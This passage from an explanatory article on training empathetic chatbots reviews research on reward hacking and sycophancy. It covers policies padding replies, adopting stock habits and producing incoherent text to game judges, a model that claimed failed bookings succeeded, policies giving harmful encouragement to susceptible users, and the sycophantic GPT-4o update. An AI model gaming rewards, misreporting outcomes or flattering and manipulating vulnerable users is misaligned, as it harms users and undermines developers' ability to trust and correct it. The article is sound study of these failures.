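WorldPM's scores are not directly comparable with the others. The other five judges had to be right in both orders, but WorldPM is a scalar model that scores each reply separately, so there is no order to swap. Random guessing would score 50% on WorldPM's test and 25% on the generative judges' test. If the 32B judge is right in both orders on 69% of outside pairs, its ordinary accuracy is between 69% (if it fails the rest in both orders) and 84.5% (if it gets each of the rest right in one order). WorldPM's 78.29% falls inside that range, so the table can't show which of the two is more accurate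 on unfamiliar replies.

The trained 32B judge beat the untrained Qwen3-32B by 16 points on in-domain tests and 12 points on out-of-domain tests, so most of the improvement carried over. The 8B judge gained 7 points in-domain but only 3 out-of-domain.

Gemini is the only judge that did better on the outside test than on the researchers' own. Zhang and colleagues conclude from its weaker result on their own test that general-purpose models don't fully capture the reasoning that empathy requires. But Gemini scored 92% on unfamiliar replies, 23 points above the 32B judge, which fits poorly with that conclusion. They had a practical reason for not using Gemini as the reward. It needed a prompt thousands of tokens long, written with psychologists, and did far worse when they shortened the prompt.

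### What 98% can mean

If individual annotators match the majority view of empathy about 85% of the time, no model of that majority view could reach 98% accuracy against one annotator's labels. A score that high would mean either that the pairs are so unequal that almost everyone would agree on them, as when one reply is kind and the other harmful, or that the labels follow a pattern more regular than human opinion.

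Echo-N1's preference pairs set Gemini's rewritten and polished "golden" replies, which were usually longer, against its lower-graded ones. A model could learn to recognise signs of rewriting and pick the right reply nearly every time without measuring how well it met the user's needs. Length could work too. If the golden reply were longer in 95% of pairs, for example, a rule that always picked the longer reply would score 95%.

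The results on the outside test suggest that WorldPM and the 32B judge owe part of their scores to regularities in the pairs they were trained on. When Kimi-K2 wrote the replies, WorldPM's score fell by 19.7 points and the 32B judge's by 24.3. The score of Gemini, which was not trained on the pairs, did not fall. Harder pairs could also lower a score, but they would presumably have lowered Gemini's too. Gemini's result would be less impressive if a Gemini-based process also produced the outside labels, because its score would then partly measure agreement with itself.

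Some easy checks would help to separate the explanations. A developer could report how well a rule based only on length does on the same pairs, or polish the weaker replies too, so that polish no longer shows which reply is better. People who had no part in the labelling could judge a sample of the pairs without seeing the grades, which would show how much agreement is possible. PERM's user study came closer to this kind of independent judgement by asking people to compare replies from trained chatbots.

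Even the outside test differs from training, where the judge compares a reply from the policy, which started as Qwen3-32B, with a reference answer from Gemini. Gemini wrote both replies in the home test, and Kimi-K2 wrote both in the outside test. A judge that had learned to prefer Gemini's style could do well on the home test and passably on the outside test, but still mark down the policy's replies in training for not sounding like Gemini.

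## How a policy learns to game the scores

A judge's preference for Gemini's style might not hurt its test results. But the policy can exploit that preference during training, because it controls what it writes and earns reward for anything that raises the score.

### How a useful clue becomes a loophole

Suppose longer replies to upset users are usually better, because people who take the trouble to understand someone also tend to write more. A reward model trained on such replies might end up with the score

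quality + 0.01 × number of words.

The length term does no harm on replies like those in the reward model's training data, and it may improve accuracy there. But the policy can write longer replies without showing more understanding. A 300-word reply of quality 2 scores 2 + 3 = 5.0, while a 60-word reply of quality 3 scores 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. Adding a hundred words raises the score as much as a full point of quality does, and is far easier.

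GRPO makes the bias toward longer replies worse. If four equally good replies run to 50, 60, 70 and 80 words, their scores differ by at most 0.3. After GRPO divides by the spread, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, as large as if the replies had differed greatly in quality. The policy shifts toward longer replies, so the next group is longer, and the longest reply in it again scores highest. Nothing in the score stops this, so replies can keep getting longer until they reach the program's maximum length.

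How soon a policy finds a loophole seems to depend on how often good replies already contain the rewarded feature. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter policy against a prompted judge with a deliberate flaw in the reward, a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. Each was tried on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

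In three of those runs, the feature was about as common in successful replies as in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps (odds ratios of 0.91 to 1.09), and exploitation began between steps 68 and 116. In two others, it was much less common in successful replies (0.53 and 0.57), and exploitation began only after step 450. There were only six runs, but they suggest that a policy will learn to exploit length early if the better replies in its training are usually the longer ones.

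The planted flaws also made the policy's answers worse. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

### The rise and fall of quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of what happens as a policy is trained to raise its score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large *gold* reward model instead. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on its labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

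The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in gold score closely followed the formula

d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 16 replies gives a divergence of 1.8 and a d of about 1.4.

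If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the gain in true quality rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Beyond that point the replies are worse than before any optimisation, while the proxy score typically keeps rising. These constants are only illustrative. Reaching d = 5 would require picking the best of about 200 billion replies. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2, so the declines they saw in best-of-n came much sooner.

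For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was d(a − b log d). Quality again rises and then falls as d grows, but the constants are not comparable with those for best-of-n. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for example, quality peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4.

Simple random error in the proxy would not produce the falling part of the curve. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, true quality then rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score, so it improves more slowly than the score but never declines. A decline points to another kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from familiar text. Length could cause such an error, since a few more words may help a 60-word reply, while a few hundred more could obscure its good parts.

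In these experiments, a KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

### What later work has changed

Later work has found the same rise and fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a result that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. In that study, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's preferences between replies surprisingly well. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

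Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. While K is well below log M, more optimisation helps. Beyond that, the data contain too little information to support further gains, and the policy risks exploiting errors instead. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only log 2, or about 0.7, to the useful value of K, so collecting more labels is a slow way to make heavy optimisation safe.

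Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores with noise-free labels and about 95% or 96% with noisy ones, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They tested best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled replies, not a reinforcement learning run.

Policy size may matter more than it first appeared. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies of four sizes against a judge that reasoned before its verdict. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of runs of about 460 steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.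 Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, although they may simply change more with each step.

### Replies that grew to the limit

Zhang and colleagues observed the length loophole when they trained a policy for Echo-N1 on scores from WorldPM, the scalar reward model that got 98% on their own empathy test. Within a few training steps, replies grew to the maximum length the program allowed. WorldPM scored replies mainly by length, because the preferred reply in its training pairs was usually the longer one. A manual check confirmed that longer replies were often better, but length should have been only one of several criteria.

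Zhang and colleagues tracked entropy, reply length and reward during the run. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is high when many tokens are plausible choices and low when the policy strongly favors a few. Length and reward rose with entropy, and reward was close to its maximum when entropy peaked and began to fall. The policy had sampled a wider range of replies, the long ones had scored well, and training had made it produce them consistently.

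With Echo-N1's own judges, entropy also rose and then fell, but the reward climbed steadily without a sudden jump. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that generative reward models are more robust than scalar ones. Other features of their setup could also have helped, which weakens that evidence. Their empathy judge compared each reply with a reference answer, gave only a pass or a fail, and was used alongside a humanlikeness judge. A smooth reward curve also doesn't show that the replies were getting better.

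### Harmless habits in most replies

A chatbot's reward can keep rising while its performance gets worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot on a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences and evaluated it on MindEval, a test that uses multi-turn mental health conversations. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Scores from two other judges also fell.

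The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Other habits included asking several questions at once and ending with a question that offered two options. Baldo and colleagues listed 20 such patterns. By the end of training, over 90% of replies contained at least one, and the average reply contained more than four. The largest drop on MindEval was in the rating for natural language free of repeated phrases and templates, which fell from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 late in training.

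Any one of these replies might be good. A counsellor can say "Okay" without harming anyone, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time cannot detect that the policy says it to most people. When the team trained on whole conversations, so that the reward model also had the policy's earlier replies, the reward score still rose while the MindEval score fell, and many of the same habits appeared.

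They also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs that compared clean replies with ones that had the known habits. Its accuracy on held-out preferences barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on the new reward model declined in the same way, but mostly through different habits. The retraining seems to have closed some loopholes but left others that were just as easy to find.

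### Repetition that passes for strong feeling

Some exploits are less subtle. The strange outputs that Echo-N1 collected as hard negatives came from a policy whose reward, set by a prompted judge, kept rising. Echo-N1 gives the example of the "you, you, you" passage that Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook for human writing. The passage begins by dismissing secular morality, repeatedly tells the listener that they are free, loved and brave, and then breaks down into a single repeated word.

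The judge's instructions list fragmented sentences and exaggerated emotion as signs of a machine, but Gemini attributed them to a person overwhelmed by emotion.

The same explanation would excuse almost any flaw in an emotional passage. If a judge accepts incoherence as a sign of passion, a policy's writing can become less coherent without losing reward, as long as it also becomes more intense. Written reasoning helps a developer see where the judge went wrong, but in this case it also led the judge away from the right answer.

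### Accurate judges that train badly

Echo-N1's judge without context did well on both accuracy tests but failed as a reward. The judge with context missed most of the strange outputs, but it was the only one the team considered usable.

The accuracy tests could not have revealed the first judge's weakness, which let its policy produce replies that didn't follow logically from the conversation. A judge given only the reply can correctly identify who wrote it without detecting that it makes no sense as an answer. The strange outputs didn't test for this either, because they came from a policy that had exploited a different judge's flaws.

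The reason the judge with context held up is less obvious. Perhaps Echo-N1's policy rarely wrote anything like the strange outputs at the start, so training had little to reinforce. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the two planted flaws that their policy never exploited. But Zhang and colleagues describe the difference between their two judges only in general terms, so it is unclear how much better the second policy was.

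Raychev and colleagues tested more systematically whether more accurate judges produce better policies. They trained some judges to reason before choosing between two stories and others to give only the answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on pairs of stories written by people. But policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another experiment, a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

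The experiments ranked policies by their scores from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. This model was itself an answer-only judge from the same model family, so its scores may have been biased towards policies trained with similar judges. When a different language model compared the stories, it chose those from the answer-only policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy ranked higher opened with the same line. The experiments therefore don't establish that judges should avoid reasoning, though they do show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

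### A policy that learned to say everything

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, by Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, gives the most detailed account of a policy gaming a judge of everyday conversation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to predict what a person would say next in conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of short dialogues written by people. They split 11,118 dialogues at every turn to produce 76,052 training examples, each with a real reply as the target.

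Gandhi and colleagues' experiment compared two rewards, each with and without written thinking before the reply. For the first, the policy wrote 16 replies, and a judge running on the same small model compared each with the real one. The judge gave up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 point for completeness, or how much of the real reply's information was preserved. GRPO then trained the policy on the total. For the second, training raised the probability that the policy gave to the real reply, without using a judge.

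| Training | Final judge reward (out of 2) | Log-probability of real replies | Wins against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no thinking | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with thinking | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood, no thinking | | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with thinking | | −1.24 | 49.75% |

A log-probability closer to zero is better. If these figures are averages per token, the untrained policy typically gave each token of a real reply a probability of about 2.8%. Training on the judge's scores lowered that to 1.2% without thinking and 0.004% with thinking. Training on likelihood raised it to 18% and 29%, respectively.

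For the last column, two annotators compared 100 replies from each policy with the real ones without knowing which were which. A win rate of 50% would mean they found the policy's replies as appropriate as a person's. The judge-trained policies won no comparisons, even though the policy they started from won more than a third.

During training, the policies found several ways to please the judge:

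- writing extremely long replies
- confirming details that nobody had questioned
- asking unnecessary clarifying questions
- putting several alternative replies in parentheses
- repeating recent turns word for word

Most of these probably exploit the completeness criterion. A reply loses points for omitting something the real person said but not necessarily for adding things they didn't say, so the safest strategy is to say as much as possible. Parentheses let the policy fit several guesses into one reply.

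*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports the same problem in a model being trained as a judge. Its reward depended on how many points from a human critique it covered, and it learned to write too many critiques. Its developers switched to a measure that also penalises irrelevant points, but after longer training the judge began repeating identical critiques. Echo-N1's empathy judge could have a similar weakness because its reasoning score also depends on how many key steps it covers, though its training included a small length penalty.

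Gandhi and colleagues tried to repair their reward by filtering out some of the simpler tricks and adding a term based on length, but the policy learned new tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but they had been developed against a different model. The team could not afford to train against Claude, which may have weaknesses of its own that such training would expose.

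The small judge was checked against people's ratings only indirectly. On 50 examples, Claude's ratings for meaning and completeness had correlations above 0.5 with people's, and on 100 examples, the small judge's ratings had correlations above 0.5 with Claude's. If both correlations were 0.5 and the two models' errors were unrelated, the small judge's correlation with people would be only about 0.25. The check also used ordinary replies, not the kind that a policy produces after hundreds of steps of training to raise its score.

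### Why likelihood was harder to game

A policy's probabilities over all possible replies must sum to one, so giving more to rambling replies leaves less for what the person really said. Padding therefore lowers the likelihood reward, although it had raised the judge's reward.

Adding written thinking takes an extra step, because the policy must choose the words of its thoughts before it can predict the reply. For each conversation, it writes 16 thoughts without seeing the real reply. The program then calculates

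log(probability of the real reply, given the conversation and the thought)

for each one and reinforces the thoughts that score above the group's average. If one thought gives −1.1 and the average is −1.3, the policy becomes more likely to think that way. At the same time, training improves its prediction of the reply from each thought. A thought earns nothing for sounding insightful unless it makes the real reply easier to predict.

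Likelihood had a large advantage over the judge, but thinking's advantage was only 2.5 points in win rate, which could easily be chance with 100 conversations. The annotators' choices are more convincing evidence than the likelihood column, which favours policies trained to raise likelihood.

For a companion chatbot, the bigger limitation is that likelihood rewards what people usually say, which may not be kind or helpful. In one example, someone says their cat has run away and they still hope she'll come back. The policy trained with thinking says it is sorry, then adds that it has a cat too: "She's very cute." Gandhi and colleagues present this as an empathetic reply. It sounds human, but someone who has just lost a cat might not find it comforting.

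### Signs to watch for during training

Developers can't rely on the reward to reveal gaming, since a rising reward is also what success looks like. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends watching other measurements and setting limits for them before the run begins. It lists four that often change 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks:

- entropy slides downward
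- the spread of rewards within groups shrinks toward zero
- the KL divergence from the starting policy jumps
- the size of the updates to the policy's weights jumps

Measures such as entropy and the spread of scores within a group of replies are better at detecting an unstable run than a stable one that is learning the wrong behavior. Entropy rose and fell in both of Echo-N1's runs, although only one ended in maximum-length replies. A shrinking spread is also ambiguous, since all the replies in a group may pass because they are excellent or because they all use the same trick.

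Measuring the text itself is more direct. Tracking average reply length would have revealed the problem in the WorldPM run almost immediately, and counting the most common opening words would have revealed the spread of "Okay". Loss of variety is another clue, as when several of HAL's trait ratings narrowed to a small range. It is hard to know what to count, though, because each new reward model may encourage different habits.

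Wang, Hao and colleagues date the start of gaming to the first step at which the training reward has diverged from a cleaner score and a large share of the highest-scoring replies use the shortcut. They could measure both because they had planted the flaw themselves. Other developers would need a second judge without the first one's weaknesses, and would have to find the shortcut by reading replies.

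A reward model's internal representation of a reply may help detect shortcuts nobody has thought of. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to compress each reply into a set of numbers that keeps mainly what matters for preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, replies that gamed the reward lay far from the cluster formed by the starting policy's replies. The method flags a reply as an outlier if fewer than 1% of normal replies should lie that far away. A policy that isn't gaming the reward should produce about 1% outliers, so a rising share is a reason to stop training.

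A reply that is far from the starting policy is unusual but not necessarily bad. The method may also miss habits that look normal in any single reply. One message that starts with "Okay" would hardly be an outlier, and the problem appears only when most messages start that way.

The likelihood a policy assigns to real human replies can also help detect gaming, even if the policy was trained on a different reward. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, this likelihood fell sharply while the judge's reward rose. Calculating it requires only human conversations kept out of training, so there is no judge for the policy to exploit. Some decline may be harmless if the goal is to be more supportive than people usually are, but that would be a poor explanation for a drop as large as the one from −3.56 to −10.2.

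Replies that sound natural but make no sense in the conversation are the hardest to catch by measuring length, vocabulary and style, since all three may be ordinary. To find them, someone has to regularly read a sample of the chatbot's replies together with the messages they answer.

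## When pleasing the user raises the score

Padding and stock openings raise a score by exploiting a judge's mistakes. A policy can also raise its score by giving users something they like but would be better off without. Suppose a user says they plan to skip rehearsing a talk because they speak better without preparation. "Trust your instincts, you've got this" may feel more supportive than a warning, and the user may sincerely rate it higher. A more accurate reward model would not fix this problem, because it would only get better at predicting the user's rating.

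Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means going along with what a user believes or wants to hear even when it is wrong or unwise. It is a particular problem for empathy rewards because agreement and reassurance help make a reply feel empathetic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

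OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

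A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The primary signal scores an honest reply 2.0 and a flattering one 1.6, while user feedback scores them 0.3 and 0.9. The honest reply wins as long as the primary signal carries more than 60% of the weight. If its share starts at 75%, a cut of 10 percentage points leaves the honest reply ahead, but a second cut of the same size lowers the share to 55% and puts the flattering reply ahead.

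OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal is a plausible but unproven cause.

It is clearer why the tests before launch missed the problem. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the model. These all measure whether people like the replies, as the new reward signal did, so a model that had become too eager to please would do well on both. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a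 launch even when user tests look good.

### How a mild bias becomes a strong habit

Paid raters can introduce the same bias as users. They may prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such a preference affects the model's behaviour.

The analysis starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting policy. A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting policy agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing replies score 1.5 while corrections score 1.0. That gap corresponds to raters preferring agreement 62% of the time. The optimal policy then agrees 40% of the time when β is 0.5 and 97% of the time when β is 0.1.

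The effect also depends on how often the starting policy agrees with the user. If it agrees only once in 10,000 replies, the same reward gap with β at 0.1 raises agreement to just 1.5%. Training therefore adds little sycophancy to a model that is confident of its facts.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the preference data. Only pairs that compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one can create this gap. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's preferences, the gap's direction depends on the average log-odds across those pairs, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. If raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs and correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average log-odds for agreement are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, and the reward slightly favours correction.

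To measure how often reward models favour agreement over correction, researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. Training with these reward models would therefore push a chatbot towards correcting most mistaken users, but towards agreeing with a large minority of them.

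Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the replies, because that person holds the mistaken belief. If they are right, collecting empathy labels from users is harder to justify, since users may be the least likely to notice that a reply endorsed their error.

They propose penalising replies that endorse a false belief, just enough to stop training from making agreement more common than it was at the start. They derive the penalty's size mathematically but do not test it in training. The penalty also depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when a user only implies a belief or a reply endorses it through selective framing.

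### Policies that single out susceptible users

A policy can please different users in different ways. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They ran several rounds of KTO, each on new conversations.

In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and who rewarded it for encouraging them. It learned to do so within a few rounds. In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed in a way the user could not see, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

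The best-known result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users seemed independent. The policy learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training, presumably because the test prompts lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

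Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the policy looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in the booking setting the policy stopped lying and began talking users out of booking instead.

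Williams and colleagues also asked a trained policy to reason before it replied, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Reasoning like this could score well with a judge that rewards a caring analysis of the user's needs, such as PERM's resonation judge.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the team chose ratings that would reward bad behaviour. The results show what a policy can learn if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do.

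Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, later repeated three of the settings with GRPO and 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users were susceptible. They measured how much more harmful a policy's replies were to those users than to the others. Targeting emerged again, but the effect of model size depended on the setting:

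| Setting | How the policy could recognise susceptible users | Correlation between model size and targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | The prompt described them as vulnerable | −0.84 |
| General advice | They wrote as if seeking validation | +0.81 |
| Political questions | They wrote as if set in their views | +0.72 |

In the advice setting, for instance, a woman who wanted to become a model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin. The trained policy called the idea smart and told her to go for it. When a new parent asked about smoking and stress but sounded cautious, the policy suggested ways to manage stress without smoking.

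To explain the difference, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the policy that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and targeting. The link nearly reversed only when they also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, but they are also better at noticing from a user's tone that flattery will work.

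In the therapy setting, two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training targeted susceptible users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so size alone did not prevent targeting. A model's initial behaviour also did not predict what it would learn. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did not target susceptible users at first, but ended up doing so more than the two smaller models.

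The choice of algorithm may also matter. In each round of Williams and colleagues' version of KTO, the ten best-rated of 160 conversations were kept as good examples. If 1% of a policy's replies were harmful and all of them were among the top-rated, they would make up about 16% of those good examples. The GRPO groups held only five replies each, so at the same 1% rate a harmful reply would appear in about 5% of the groups. Safety training therefore has more chance to hold under GRPO. However, half of the users in the experiment were susceptible, so it does not test whether a policy trained with GRPO would also learn to identify vulnerable users if they made up only 2% of the total. The same question applies to companion chatbots, because RLVER's mood reward is a similar kind of simulated user feedback.

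### Whether warmth itself causes errors

In these experiments, users' approval was part of the reward. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) examined whether a warmer style can cause problems without that reward.

They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten replies, without using a reward model.

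The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. After warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia (TriviaQA). The average rise was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points presumably describes the worst combinations of model and condition.

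The gap between the warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a wrong answer to the question:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), a preprint, includes examples of the warm models' replies. One is the warm Mistral model's reply to a question about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It contained an apology for a mix-up, the phrase "You're absolutely right" and the wrong answer, John Swinney. The correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded that year.

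Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any fine-tuning would have increased errors as much. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm training had not generally impaired the models either, since they did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, apart from a drop in general knowledge for the smallest model.

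Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the experiment lacked a neutral control, meaning a model trained on the same kind of conversations with the replies unchanged. They added one, using 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with about 8 billion parameters each.

The neutral version also got worse. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on the original replies or the warm ones. In nine comparisons, covering three models and tests of trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge, the warm version did worse than the neutral one in four, better in four and the same in one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is *distribution shift*, the mismatch between the casual chat in the training data and the factual questions in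 the tests.

The cold control shows that the style of the replies affects accuracy when the conversations are the same. It can't show whether warmth hurts or coldness helps, since a concise style might offset some of the damage from fine-tuning. The neutral control can separate those possibilities, and it shows that ordinary fine-tuning can cause losses as large as those after warmth training. But Shi and colleagues used ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues did for their open models, and twice the learning rate, which may have increased the damage from fine-tuning itself. Many of Shi and colleagues' tests were also multiple-choice, which left a warm model less room to soften an answer.

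Prompting a model to be warm leaves its weights unchanged, so distribution shift can't explain the effects of such prompts either. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses with these prompts. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school mathematics fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6% as prompts became warmer. Llama's accuracy in mathematics rose from 39% to 65% under the warmest prompt, perhaps because the long prompt helped it organise its reasoning. Its accuracy on medical reasoning problems, however, fell by half.

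A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives warmth a larger role than their title suggests. They built a training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and one with a tone suited to the task. Most of the losses disappeared with either set. The exception was a test of honesty called MASK, which pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs:

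| Honesty score | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Training on uniformly warm replies lowered honesty in all three models and left each less honest than its counterpart trained on replies with a varied tone. The varied set included firm replies that corrected mistaken users, so the two sets differed in more than style. Still, models seem to stay more honest when their training includes disagreement as well as comfort.

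The evidence suggests that part of the general rise in errors comes from fine-tuning itself. It casts less doubt on the finding that warm models are especially unreliable with sad or mistaken users. Shi and colleagues tested models on emotional questions, but not the models trained on rewritten chat, and they did not combine emotions with false beliefs in the same way.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, also suspect the training data. They report that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no such change. To address this, they rewrite the users in the training conversations as disagreeable and pair them with warm, calming replies. This may help a model learn to be kind to users without giving in to them.

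### Training on an empathy reward

Shi and colleagues also ran the experiment that most closely resembles how companion chatbots are trained. They trained a policy with PERM's recipe, using GLM-4-9B-chat as the judge, and tested it after 500 steps.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling quality (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Trivia | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 26% | 20% |
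| Replies that resisted sycophancy | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| School mathematics | 87% | 87% |

The policy became more empathetic, but its sycophancy did not decrease. PERM's bystander judge scores replies for accuracy without reference answers, so it may fail to detect when the policy confidently endorses a mistake.

These results don't establish that the reward increased sycophancy. The change amounts to about four or five of the test's 900 answers, and the untrained model already went along with the user more than 96% of the time, which left almost no room to get worse. The drops in trivia and honesty scores are larger, but the honesty test has only 125 items and the trivia test can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing.

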